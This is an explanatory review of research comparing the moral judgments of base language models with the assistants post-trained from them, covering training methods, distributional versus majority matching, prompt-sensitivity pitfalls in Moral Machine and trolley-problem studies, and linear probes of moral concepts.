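# Moral judgments of base language models and of the assistants trained from them

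## Base models, assistants and two ways of agreeing with people

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers build chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude in two steps. First they train a network to predict how text continues, using a vast body of writing, most of it by people. This produces a base model. Then they train the base model further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. All of this further training is called post-training, and it produces an assistant model, which many papers call an "aligned", "instruct" or "chat" model.

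A base model given a moral question continues the text roughly as people who write about such questions tend to. An assistant answers as its developer trained it to, and its answer may differ from that of the base model it was trained from.

### Many writers, no single view

The first step of training, called pretraining, repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The network receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the Allen Institute for AI's family of models of the same name.

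A language model has to learn more than grammar to predict text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, points out that a model can continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 only if it has learned to multiply. To continue an argument on a web forum, it needs some representation of the people arguing, including their goals and temperaments.

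Pretraining scores a model only on how probable it made the text that people wrote, whether that text is true or false, decent or cruel. Suppose the training text contains a thousand near-identical posts asking whether it was wrong to read a partner's messages, and that 700 of the replies begin with "yes" and 300 with "no". A model that put all its probability on "yes" would be penalised very heavily on the 300, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability of the actual word falls to zero. A model that split its probability evenly would do worse than necessary on the 700. The total penalty is lowest at 70% "yes" and 30% "no". Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, make the more general point that the pretraining objective pushes a model to give each answer in proportion to the number of people who wrote it. They add that memorised text,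 and wording that hints at the coming answer, complicate this.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a toy experiment in which a small network was trained on text by authors who disagree. The text was an imaginary encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article is unsigned and has a single author, who writes only what he or she believes. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and trained the network on them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author. The articles contradicted one another, but each kept to the beliefs of one type of author. A simple classifier applied to the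 network's internal state halfway through an article identified the author's type 98% of the time.

Andreas argues that in a model trained on people who disagree, beliefs belong only to the particular author suggested by the context. It therefore makes little sense to ask what a base model itself believes. The same should hold for moral views. A base model will continue a paragraph that reads like a sermon differently from a paragraph of a con man's memoir.

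Real human text is messier than lists of propositions, but full-sized models provide evidence too. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a base model as a mixture of personas. In effect, the model first samples a speaker who might fit the context and then something that speaker might say, so its answers vary widely when the context gives few clues about the speaker. The paper compares seven base models with the assistants made from them on five collections of conversations. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own text, while the assistants predicted their own text very well and human text markedly less well. The conversations were chats and task-oriented dialogues, so the result supports the mixture account in general but does not test whether it holds for moral judgments.

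Kang and colleagues' argument holds exactly only if the training text represents the population of interest, and people who post about their moral quarrels online are hardly a random sample. Recent base models have also been trained on text that assistants wrote.

### From demonstrations to preferences

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer shows the model prompts paired with the responses it should give. In the classic account, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts, some of which came from users of OpenAI's service and some from the contractors themselves. This stage used about 13,000 prompts. As Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) define it in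 *Value Drifts*, SFT trains the model to make the demonstrated response as probable as possible given the prompt. The model is therefore still learning by imitation, but it now imitates a small group writing for one purpose instead of everybody whose text the developer had collected. If the demonstrations all take the same position on a contested moral question, the model learns that position, but if they vary, SFT can in principle reproduce the variation. Other models now write many of the demonstrations, including some in Olmo 3's SFT data.

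The next step in most recipes is preference optimization, which trains the assistant on comparisons between responses. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several outputs for the same prompt, then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output the contractors would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, to make the assistant produce responses that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its SFT version. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers don't need a separate reward model. Its method, DPO, takes pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, giving most weight to pairs that the model currently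 ranks the wrong way round.

With either method, reward depends on whether a judge prefers one answer to another, and no longer on how often people give that answer. If 60 of 100 judges prefer one reply and 40 prefer its rival, the objective does not require the assistant to produce the two in that ratio. Sorensen and colleagues object that such methods aim at an average preference and treat the variation between people as noise.

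The choice of judge also matters. Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure fits the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, not broader "human values", and they called for more work on prompts where people disagree about the right behaviour. The judge need not be a person. The training stages after SFT in *Olmo 3* drew on a set of preference pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a heuristic produced 125,000 of these pairs, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged another 125,000.

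The order of training stages also differs between model families, so "the assistant" is the product of a different process in each. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, such as the solution to a sum, and rewards the correct ones. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of six open base models and their descendants, describes several sequences. OLMo 2 used SFT, then DPO, then verifiable rewards. Apertus 1.5 had a round of reinforcement learning before DPO and a further alignment stage after it, and one variant of Olmo 3 skipped SFT.

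### Matching the majority and matching the spread

Suppose 60 of 100 people call an act acceptable and 40 call it unacceptable. Those shares are the human response distribution for that question. If a model is asked the question many times and always answers "acceptable", it has a majority match, meaning that its most likely answer is the one most people give. A model that answers "acceptable" 60% of the time and "unacceptable" 40% of the time has both a majority match and a distributional match, meaning that its answer probabilities equal the shares of people who give each answer. Sorensen and colleagues call such a model distributionally pluralistic. The term always applies with respect to a stated population, since a model that matches Americans may not match Japanese people.

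The two standards can rank models in opposite orders. A third model that answers "acceptable" 45% of the time disagrees with the majority but is only 15 percentage points from the human share. The model that always answers "acceptable" agrees with the majority but is 40 points from the human share.

Where people agree, the distinction hardly matters, because a model that always gives the answer of 98 people in 100 is only two points off. It matters more on contested questions. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, together with 51,776 verdicts from other users. They asked each model for as many verdicts per dilemma as people had given. The closest individual models, all from OpenAI, differed from people by about 25 points on average. The models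 did well on near-unanimous dilemmas, but where people split almost evenly, the gap for OpenAI's models rose to about 34 points, and even the best models often defaulted to one verdict, usually "acceptable". Russo and colleagues did not compare base models with the assistants, so their figures do not show where the gap comes from.

Assistants also vary in how strongly they favour one answer. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports how much probability each of eight models gave its most likely rating when rating moral questions on a seven-point scale. The probability was 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.69 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

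Neither kind of match makes an answer morally right, and a distributional match is not always desirable. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should be able to describe it, but should not assert it in half its replies. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a model that matches the distribution of opinion would also express harmful opinions if they are common enough. They defend distributional matching for uses such as simulating a population or piloting a survey, where a model that gives only the majority view is useless. Moral questions don't fit neatly into either case, since some have an answer that nearly everyone accepts and others divide thoughtful people.

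An assistant that gives the same answer every time can still present several views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that an assistant's long reply often covers many of the useful, distinct answers that its base model gives one at a time. An assistant that always writes "some would object to this, others would not" shows its reader both views, but it scores badly when a researcher forces it to choose. Developers have also seldom aimed for a distributional match. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many papers audit models for such mismatches but few try to remove them through training.

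### Restraint, and where it could come from

Philosophers use the term "side constraint" for a rule against a kind of act, such as harming someone as a means, that holds even when breaking it would bring better results. For example, a sheriff might be able to prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man. Someone who judges by results alone has to weigh one ruined life against the deaths, but someone who accepts a side constraint against punishing the innocent will refuse to frame him, however many people would die. Most condemnations of theft or lying could come from either kind of moral thinking, because theft and lies usually have bad results too.

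Current assistants lean towards rules. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that most models, in most scenarios, gave the rule-breaking action a probability below 0.25. Newer and larger models were more decisive than older ones, and the paper tentatively attributes this to preference training. But the models also differ in size and pretraining, and the leaning towards rules could have come from either pretraining or preference training.

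A model's reluctance to endorse or commit wrongful acts is "inherited restraint" if it comes from imitating human text, and "imposed restraint" if it appears only after post-training. "Reluctance" here means only a low probability of approving the act or carrying it out.

A man asks whether he may take £40 from his elderly neighbour's purse, given that she will never notice. Given this question as a post on an advice forum, a base model will very likely continue with a reply that condemns the idea, because most people who answer such posts do. An assistant will also tell him no. Its answer may be carried over from the base model, or it may come from later training, in which contractors wrote disapproving demonstrations and judges preferred disapproving replies. We can't tell which from the answer alone.

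If the man's question appears in a forum where thieves trade tips, the base model may well continue with encouragement, while the assistant will probably still decline. The assistant's restraint could still be partly inherited from pretraining. On Marks and colleagues' account, pretraining teaches a model to portray many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A character who disapproves of robbing the elderly was then already available, and post-training made that character appear more regularly. The disapproval would be inherited, and post-training would have imposed its consistency across settings. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, but it shows that "inherited" and "imposed" can apply to different aspects of one answer.

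### Two questions about a model pair

A base model and the assistant its developer trained from it form a model pair. They share an architecture and pretraining, so a difference between their answers to the same question suggests an effect of post-training, unless it comes from how the question was asked.

Post-training could move a model's moral answers towards the human response distribution or away from it. Early evidence from related subjects suggested that it moves them away. Sorensen and colleagues compared the answers of Gemma 7B, a Google model, with those of American respondents on an international opinion survey. On a scale where zero means identical, the distance was 0.36 for the base model and 0.52 for the assistant. However, this evidence comes from opinion questions and from models dating from 2024 or before.

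Research on finished assistants cannot show which part of their restraint was present before post-training. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models diverged further from a human sample as they grew in scale and capability. Models from the same company differed from people in similar ways, which is consistent with post-training being the cause, but the author did not make that claim strongly. Bhatia and colleagues tracked models closely through SFT and preference optimization and left the contribution of pretraining to future work. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers need the base model's answer to the same question they ask the assistant, but a base model does not treat a question as something to answer.

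## How to put the same moral question to a base model and an assistant

To get a moral verdict from a base model, a researcher has to write a text that the verdict would naturally continue. A typical prompt gives the question, lists the possible answers under the letters A and B, and ends with "Answer:". Some researchers first include one or more solved examples to show what should follow. A researcher can ask an assistant the question directly. The base model and the assistant may therefore get different prompts, or process the same prompt differently, and either difference alone can change the answers.

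### Sampling answers and reading probabilities

Researchers can estimate a model's answer distribution by running the same prompt many times and counting the answers. Russo and colleagues ran each of their Reddit dilemmas 32 times on average. The counts depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how the program uses the model's probabilities to draw each token. At temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. In between, it raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1, so T = 0.6 turns a 60–40 split between two answers into roughly 66–34. In Russo and colleagues' data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's answers and people's from 34 percentage points to 25.

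Sampling also adds random error to the result. If the probability of an "acceptable" verdict were exactly 50% for both people and a model, the share of "acceptable" verdicts in samples of 32 from each would still differ by about ten percentage points on average.

Alternatively, the researcher can read the probabilities directly. If the answer is a single token, the researcher looks up the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. Other tokens also have some probability, so the researcher normalizes the two figures by dividing each by their sum, which makes them add up to 100%.

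Normalizing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" can be misleading when a base model gives both answers little probability. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.03 and "no" 0.02. These normalize to 60% and 40%, which would match a public divided 60 to 40. But the other 95% of the probability is on tokens such as "It", "Honestly" or a line break, and the calculation ignores whatever verdicts would have followed them. The true share of "yes" could be anywhere from 3%, if they all led to "no", to 98%, if they all led to "yes".

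Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, show that the missing probability can't change the leading answer if it is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In their example, a model is asked what a person should use to submerge themselves in water, and it gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The missing 0.10 is too small to close the gap of 0.20, so it can't affect a majority match. It could still affect a distributional match, because the share for "whirlpool bath" could be anywhere between 55% and 65%.

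Some of the missing probability goes to other wordings of the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this problem with "computer" and "PC". Similarly, "nope" and "never" take probability from "no". If one verdict has more synonyms in common use than the other, normalization will understate that verdict's probability.

Listing the answer options in the prompt makes a model much more likely to choose one of them. On multiple-choice exam questions, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that showing the options raised the total probability on them from 0% to 67% on average, even when the prompt left out the question. With lettered options and one solved example, the figure came close to 100% for all six models they tested. A high figure may therefore show only that the model has picked up the format. Higher probability on the options also didn't always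 bring better answers. Two of the three base models scored best on the bare question, where the options held the least probability, while the strongest instruction-tuned models did well only when the prompt listed the options. These models are old, and the paper had no proper pair of a base model and an assistant trained from it. Still, its results suggest that the same prompt can suit an assistant and handicap a base model.

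Reading the first token works less well for assistants, which may begin with a courtesy or a caveat. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the option the assistant chose in its written answer. For Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, the two differed on 51.4% of exam questions. The effect on scores varies by model. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Google's Gemma 7B assistant scored 30.2% on an exam when graded on its first tokens and 50.8% when graded on its written answers, while a Mistral assistant of the same size scored about 53% either way.

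### Measuring the distance from people

For a question with two answers, the simplest measure is the absolute difference between the share of people who answer "acceptable" and the share of the model's answers that do:

Δ = |p(people) − p(model)|

Researchers average this over all the questions. For questions with more than two answers, they can use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences across the answers. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with no overlap. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to give three answers in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20%. It gave the first answer 98% of the time, a distance of about 0.48 from the requested proportions.

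The same paper shows that the result depends on what the researcher asks for. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 questions from American opinion surveys. When it answered in the role of 100 different respondents, the distance between its answers and the real distribution was 0.46. When it stated the distribution in one reply, the distance was 0.22. An assistant's description of public opinion is so poor a guide to the spread of its own answers that a study mixing the two would be comparing different measures.

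Moral Machine studies use another measure, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). In the Moral Machine experiment, a self-driving car's brakes fail and respondents choose which of two groups it should spare. The groups differ at random in attributes such as age, number and species. An attribute's AMCE is the change in a group's chance of being spared when that attribute changes, averaged over everything else that varies. If respondents spare the younger group 75% of the time and the older group 25%, the AMCE for age is 0.5, which is roughly the value for human respondents.

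*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) calculated nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs) for each of 52 models. It measured how far each model was from people as the Euclidean distance between their two sets of AMCEs. A version of GPT-4 from January 2024 came closest, at 0.6. The GPT-4 models mostly had the same preferences as people, but stronger. For example, their AMCE for sparing humans over pets was above 0.9, compared with 0.6 for people. An AMCE averages over many scenarios, so it shows which attributes influence a model's choices but not whether the model matches people on any particular dilemma.

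### What an even split can hide

A model that didn't understand the questions and answered at random would say "acceptable" about half the time. On a contested question, its answers would look just like those of a divided public. Russo and colleagues' dilemmas are spread evenly across levels of human agreement from 50% to 100%, so random answers would differ from people's by about 25 points on average, roughly the same as the best individual models' answers.

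The AMCE has a similar weakness, because a model with definite preferences that people don't share can be further from people than one with no preferences. A coin toss has an AMCE of zero on every attribute, so its distance from the human values that Ahmad and Takemoto quote is roughly 1.1 to 1.2. They measured a distance of 1.2 for Claude 3 Opus and 1.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

A fixed preference for one label can produce the same illusion. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested an early OLMo model after SFT and found that it chose the option labelled "Case 2" in 99% of 50,000 Moral Machine scenarios. They had balanced the options so that each attribute appeared equally often under either label, so most of the model's AMCEs came out near zero. Balancing prevents a label bias from being mistaken for a moral preference, but the resulting 50% choice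 rate may not reflect any moral judgment.

The wording of a prompt also affects who seems to be speaking. Russo and colleagues' main prompt begins "You are an impartial moral evaluator". An assistant treats this as an instruction, but a base model treats it as the first line of an unknown document, so its verdict will depend on the sort of author the line suggests.

Assistants sometimes decline to choose, which complicates the comparison. Oh and Demberg left out Llama 2 13B Chat because its reply to most scenarios was that it could not choose between the two cases. The smaller Llama 2 7B Chat gave a valid answer about 80% of the time. A researcher who discards the refusals compares only some of the assistant's responses with the base model's.

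The formatting around a question can change a model's answer. When Oh and Demberg put pairs of vertical bars after the instruction and after the scenarios, Llama 3 8B changed its answer in 28% of cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because they sampled at temperature 0.6.

Assistants also have their own format, called a chat template, because developers train them on conversations in which special markers separate the user's words from the reply. If the assistant gets its template and the base model gets a plain prompt, the comparison mixes the effect of the format with the effect of post-training. In one test, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the weights. They asked the models to draw answers at random in stated proportions, a task with no moral content. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B had an average distance of 0.20 from the targets and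 the assistant had 0.46, so post-training alone changed the answers in this test.

### Relabelling the Moral Machine

Oh and Demberg checked an earlier study by Takemoto, which had compared several assistants with people on the Moral Machine. They first reproduced his results for Llama 2 7B Chat with 50,000 scenarios. Then they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the scenarios. The model now almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

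The cause lay partly in how Takemoto's program generated the scenarios. The option that favoured the elderly appeared as "Case 1" 6,385 times and as "Case 2" 2,071 times. A model that tended to choose "Case 1" would therefore seem to favour the elderly.

Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios with balanced options and gave four assistants 16 versions of each. The versions differed by small edits, such as swapping the labels or the order of the options, changing the punctuation between sections, or turning the instruction into a question. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.61% of scenarios. Llama 3 8B did so in 1.28%, and the other two in practically none.

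They also wrote scenarios with an obvious answer, in which one option killed people and the other spared them. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time on average with "Case" labels and 94% with letters. Llama 2 7B Chat chose correctly 90% of the time with "Case" labels but 51% with letters, which is no better than guessing. Its answers to real dilemmas in the lettered format are therefore not evidence of its moral leanings.

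Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas, but the results for the largest model can be read more mildly. In scenarios where the groups differed in one main attribute, they compared three answers at a time, from the original prompt and two variants. Llama 3.1 70B's answers disagreed in 16% of cases when the choice was between humans and pets, 22% when it was between more and fewer lives, and 70% when it was between men and women. People have only a weak preference between men and women, so a model that matched them would choose each side about half the time, and three independent answers would disagree about 75% of the time. Changing answers count against a model that is supposed to have one settled view, but a model needs them to match the distribution of people's answers when people are evenly divided. The more worrying result is that changing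 a label can shift the share of each answer.

### Rewording the trolley problem

In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, which does not reason this way. That is, o1-mini was more willing to sacrifice one person to save five. The researchers tested both models on two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path.

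Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study with the original prompts and 1,000 runs per model and dilemma, and found broadly the same pattern. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so he used o3-mini and o3 as the reasoning models. He then tried four wordings, with 100 runs each. The original was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", with instructions to answer yes or no and give the number of deaths. He reversed the order to "No or Yes" in one variant, described the scenario in full in another, and asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible" in a third. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model endorsed the sacrifice.

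| Dilemma and model | Original | Reversed order | Described in full | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
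| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

On the original trolley prompt, GPT-4o answered "yes" to pulling the lever in 14% of runs and "no" in 17%. In the other 69%, it refused or gave no clear answer, so the low "yes" rate does not reflect opposition to pulling the lever. Discarding the runs without a clear answer could make opinion look almost evenly split.

Himmelreich thinks the phrase "Should I...?" triggers safety refusals, but the full description also ends with "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o answered "yes" to it every time. As printed in the paper, both successful rewordings also drop the request for the number of deaths, so it is unclear which change mattered. "Is it permissible?" is also a different question from "Should I?", since an act can be permissible without being what one ought to do. GPT-4o-mini's results need particular caution, because it still said "yes" to the trolley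 problem 91% of the time when Himmelreich reversed what "yes" meant.

Some answers, however, barely changed when the prompt was reworded. GPT-4o endorsed pushing the person off the bridge in one of the 1,000 runs with the original prompt and in none of the 400 later runs across the four wordings. This consistency is much better evidence of a stable tendency than any single result on the trolley problem.

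The answers also varied by date. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt in 30% of runs on 5 March 2026 and in 14% on 14 March, although OpenAI's service reported the same model version both times. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its filtering or other software around the model. Researchers can avoid this problem by running models with downloadable weights on their own machines.

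### Comparing a model pair fairly

Neither of these studies included a base model. To extend such tests to a base model and the assistant trained from it, a researcher should put the same questions to both in the same plain format, then put them to the assistant again in its chat template. Differences between the two models in the plain format come from their weights, and any change in the assistant's answers between formats comes from the template.

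Researchers should also use the same method to get answers from both models. Sampling at temperature 1 is safer than reading first-token probabilities, because an assistant's first token can differ from the answer it goes on to write. Researchers who use probabilities instead should report the total probability of the answer options next to each normalized share, so that a 60% share counts for less when the options total 5% of the probability than when they total 95%. The results should list refusals in a separate column.

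Each question should appear with its options in both orders, under more than one set of labels, and in several wordings, including one that swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no". If the base model needs solved examples, the assistant's prompt should include them too. The examples should contain equal numbers of each answer, or they may teach the models to favor one answer as well as to follow the format.

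The comparison also needs some questions with obvious answers, such as whether to spare people or kill them. Suppose a base model splits 50–50 on a dilemma and its assistant chooses one side 90% of the time. If the base model reliably gets the obvious questions right, post-training has probably changed the verdict. If it doesn't, the assistant may just be better at reading the question.

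## Moral distinctions a base model learns from text

Base models can distinguish most acts that people condemn from most acts that people approve of, and this ability begins to appear early in pretraining. Plain questions often fail to reveal this ability, so the same base model can do very poorly on one test of moral knowledge and well on another.

### Early evidence from BERT and OPT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for moral norms in BERT, an early Google model trained to fill in missing words, mainly in English books and Wikipedia articles. Because of this training, BERT is not strictly a base model, but nobody had trained it to judge conduct. The researchers first gave it sentences with a gap, such as "Stealing money is a ___ behaviour". They discarded the answer "common" as too general. BERT's most probable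 remaining word was "criminal" for stealing money, but "dangerous" for helping old people and "social" for harming animals.

BERT's internal representations were more informative. The team turned verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and recorded the list of numbers BERT used to represent each question. They found the axis along which these lists varied most and used a phrase's position on that axis as its moral score. The scores correlated at 0.78 with the share of "yes" answers that 29 students gave to such questions, and at 0.79 with the answers of 234 people recruited online. The team also scored 966 pairs of similar sentences from ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios, and the acceptable sentence scored higher in 84% of pairs.

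Some scores clearly disagreed with people's answers. Eating meat scored −0.6, the same as stealing, although most of the online participants approved of eating meat. When the team picked verbs at random, the scores correlated only moderately with people's answers, or not at all. Scores can correlate with people's answers across many acts without matching their distribution, because the score for any one act can still be far from the share of people who approve of it.

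*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) tested base models from Meta's OPT family. The study relies on moral foundations theory, which traces people's moral intuitions to a few basic concerns. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists the original five as care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity, which concerns purity and pollution. According to the theory, American liberals appeal mostly to care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five.

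Simmons gave each model a scenario, a political identity and a verdict, let it write about 50 words of justification, and counted the words associated with each moral foundation. For the largest OPT model in the study and three fine-tuned OpenAI models, 49 of the 60 measured effects went in the expected direction. The models used more words about care and fairness when writing as a liberal, and more about loyalty, authority and sanctity when writing as a conservative. The other 11 effects were smaller than one percentage point. Larger OPT models tended to show the pattern more strongly, but Simmons tested only five OPT models.

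### Recent base models on moral questions

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) put moral questions to four more recent base models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, a Mistral model and an OLMo 2 model. One set of questions came from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgments. A typical item is a claim, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", which the model has to continue with "True" or "False".

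When asked directly, the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model did barely better than chance, and the 70-billion one was right about 75% of the time. The Llama assistants scored roughly eight percentage points higher than their base models. These results alone would suggest that small base models know little about everyday morality and that post-training teaches them some of it.

The researchers then had the base models label the claims using Internal Coherence Maximization, which needs no human answers. The method starts by labelling a few claims "True" or "False" at random, then repeatedly adds or changes a label. It usually keeps a change if the whole set becomes easier for the model to predict, meaning that the model gives each label a high probability when shown all the other labelled claims. It also penalises contradictions, such as ranking A above B and B above A. With this method,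 all four base models labelled at least 81% of the Norm Bank claims correctly, more than the assistants did when asked directly or shown many solved examples.

The process used no human moral labels, so the small Llama must already have had most of the relevant knowledge, even though asking it directly had not drawn that knowledge out. However, the models may have seen some of the answers, because Norm Bank and ETHICS were both public before training began.

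Results varied more on ETHICS. The Mistral model's score rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality but only from 49% to 60% on the utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. ETHICS also excludes ambiguous scenarios, so a high score shows that a model agrees with the majority on fairly clear cases but doesn't show whether a base model reproduces the division of opinion on hard ones.

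Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, used a simpler test that avoids the "True or False" format. They gave seven base models and their assistants short phrases followed only by the word "is", then compared the probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable" and "good", with that of 14 disapproving ones. The phrases came in pairs, for example comforting a crying child at the playground and mocking one. In 94 to 97% of pairs, the models leaned more towards approval for the better act. However, the 28 words together had only 2 to 3% of the probability, so most continuations would not have begun with a verdict.

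### Reading a hidden state with a linear probe

A model's answers depend on how the researcher asks, so many researchers also look inside the model. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. In a small model the list has a couple of thousand entries.

A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to these numbers in order to read off one piece of information. They collect sentences labelled "wrong" or "acceptable", run them through the model and record the hidden state h at the last token of each. Then they look for weights w and a constant b that make the following score positive for the wrong acts and negative for the acceptable ones:

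score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with (3, 5) for a theft, (2, 1) for a lie, (−2, 4) for a gift and (−3, 1) for a rescue. A probe with weights of 1 and 0 would separate the theft and lie from the gift and rescue using only the first entry. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe's score measures how far a sentence's hidden state lies along it. Researchers can also find a direction without fitting a probe, by subtracting the average hidden state of one group from that of the other. Here that gives (5, 0.5), which points almost entirely along the first entry.

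The researchers then test the probe on sentences that were not used to train it. If it labels well over half of them correctly, the hidden state contains information that distinguishes the two groups. That information need not be moral. If most of the wrong acts involve words such as "stole" and "killed", the probe may be detecting violent vocabulary. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the model's answers change.

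*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) addresses the vocabulary problem in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining. The study applied probes to 37 copies from the first 36,000 training steps. When two sentences differed in a single morally loaded word, a probe could tell them apart by step 1,000, and accuracy later levelled off at about 97%. When the moral difference depended on how several words combined, a probe could not tell the sentences apart until about step 5,000, and accuracy levelled off near 77%.

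The most informative sentences had the same components in swapped roles, as in the invented pair "He lied to the murderer to save his friend" and "He lied to his friend to save the murderer". A probe given only which words appeared would have classified 57% of the study's sentences correctly, but one given the model's hidden states classified 85% correctly. So at this early stage the model already represented, to some degree, who did what to whom and whether it was bad.

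Moral concepts also became organized in this period. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tracked the directions for six moral foundations through the same 37 copies. At step 0 their average cosine similarity was 0.06, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The directions had become more similar by steps 2,000 to 5,000, then slowly diverged while the probes' accuracy kept rising. An earlier run of the analysis showed spikes every 5,000 steps, but these came from randomness in fitting the probes and disappeared once the random seed was fixed.

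### Five moral foundations in seven base models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared seven base models (7 to 70 billion parameters) from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with the assistants made from them. They assembled about 200 short scenarios for each of the five foundations and a similar set about breaches of social convention. They computed a direction for each foundation by the subtraction method, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, because a direction that had captured only the style of the scenarios should fail to sort those posts.

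In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, posts about the foundation scored higher along that foundation's direction than a social-norm baseline did. The separation, measured as the average distance one group's scores would have to shift to match the other's, ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. It was usually largest for authority, with a median of 0.39, and smallest for loyalty, with a median of 0.24.

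The separations are real but often small. Yu and colleagues report an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.55 in every combination. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen post about the foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the baseline, so 0.5 would mean the score carries no information. They used the layer with the widest separation for each combination, which tends to inflate the figures.

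Post-training raised the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B and the separation for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral 7B. It lowered all five separations in Qwen2.5 7B, by 0.09 to 0.34, and barely changed them in Llama 3.1 70B. The comparison uses the layer that was best for the base model, so a fall could be partly because the assistant separates the posts better at another layer.

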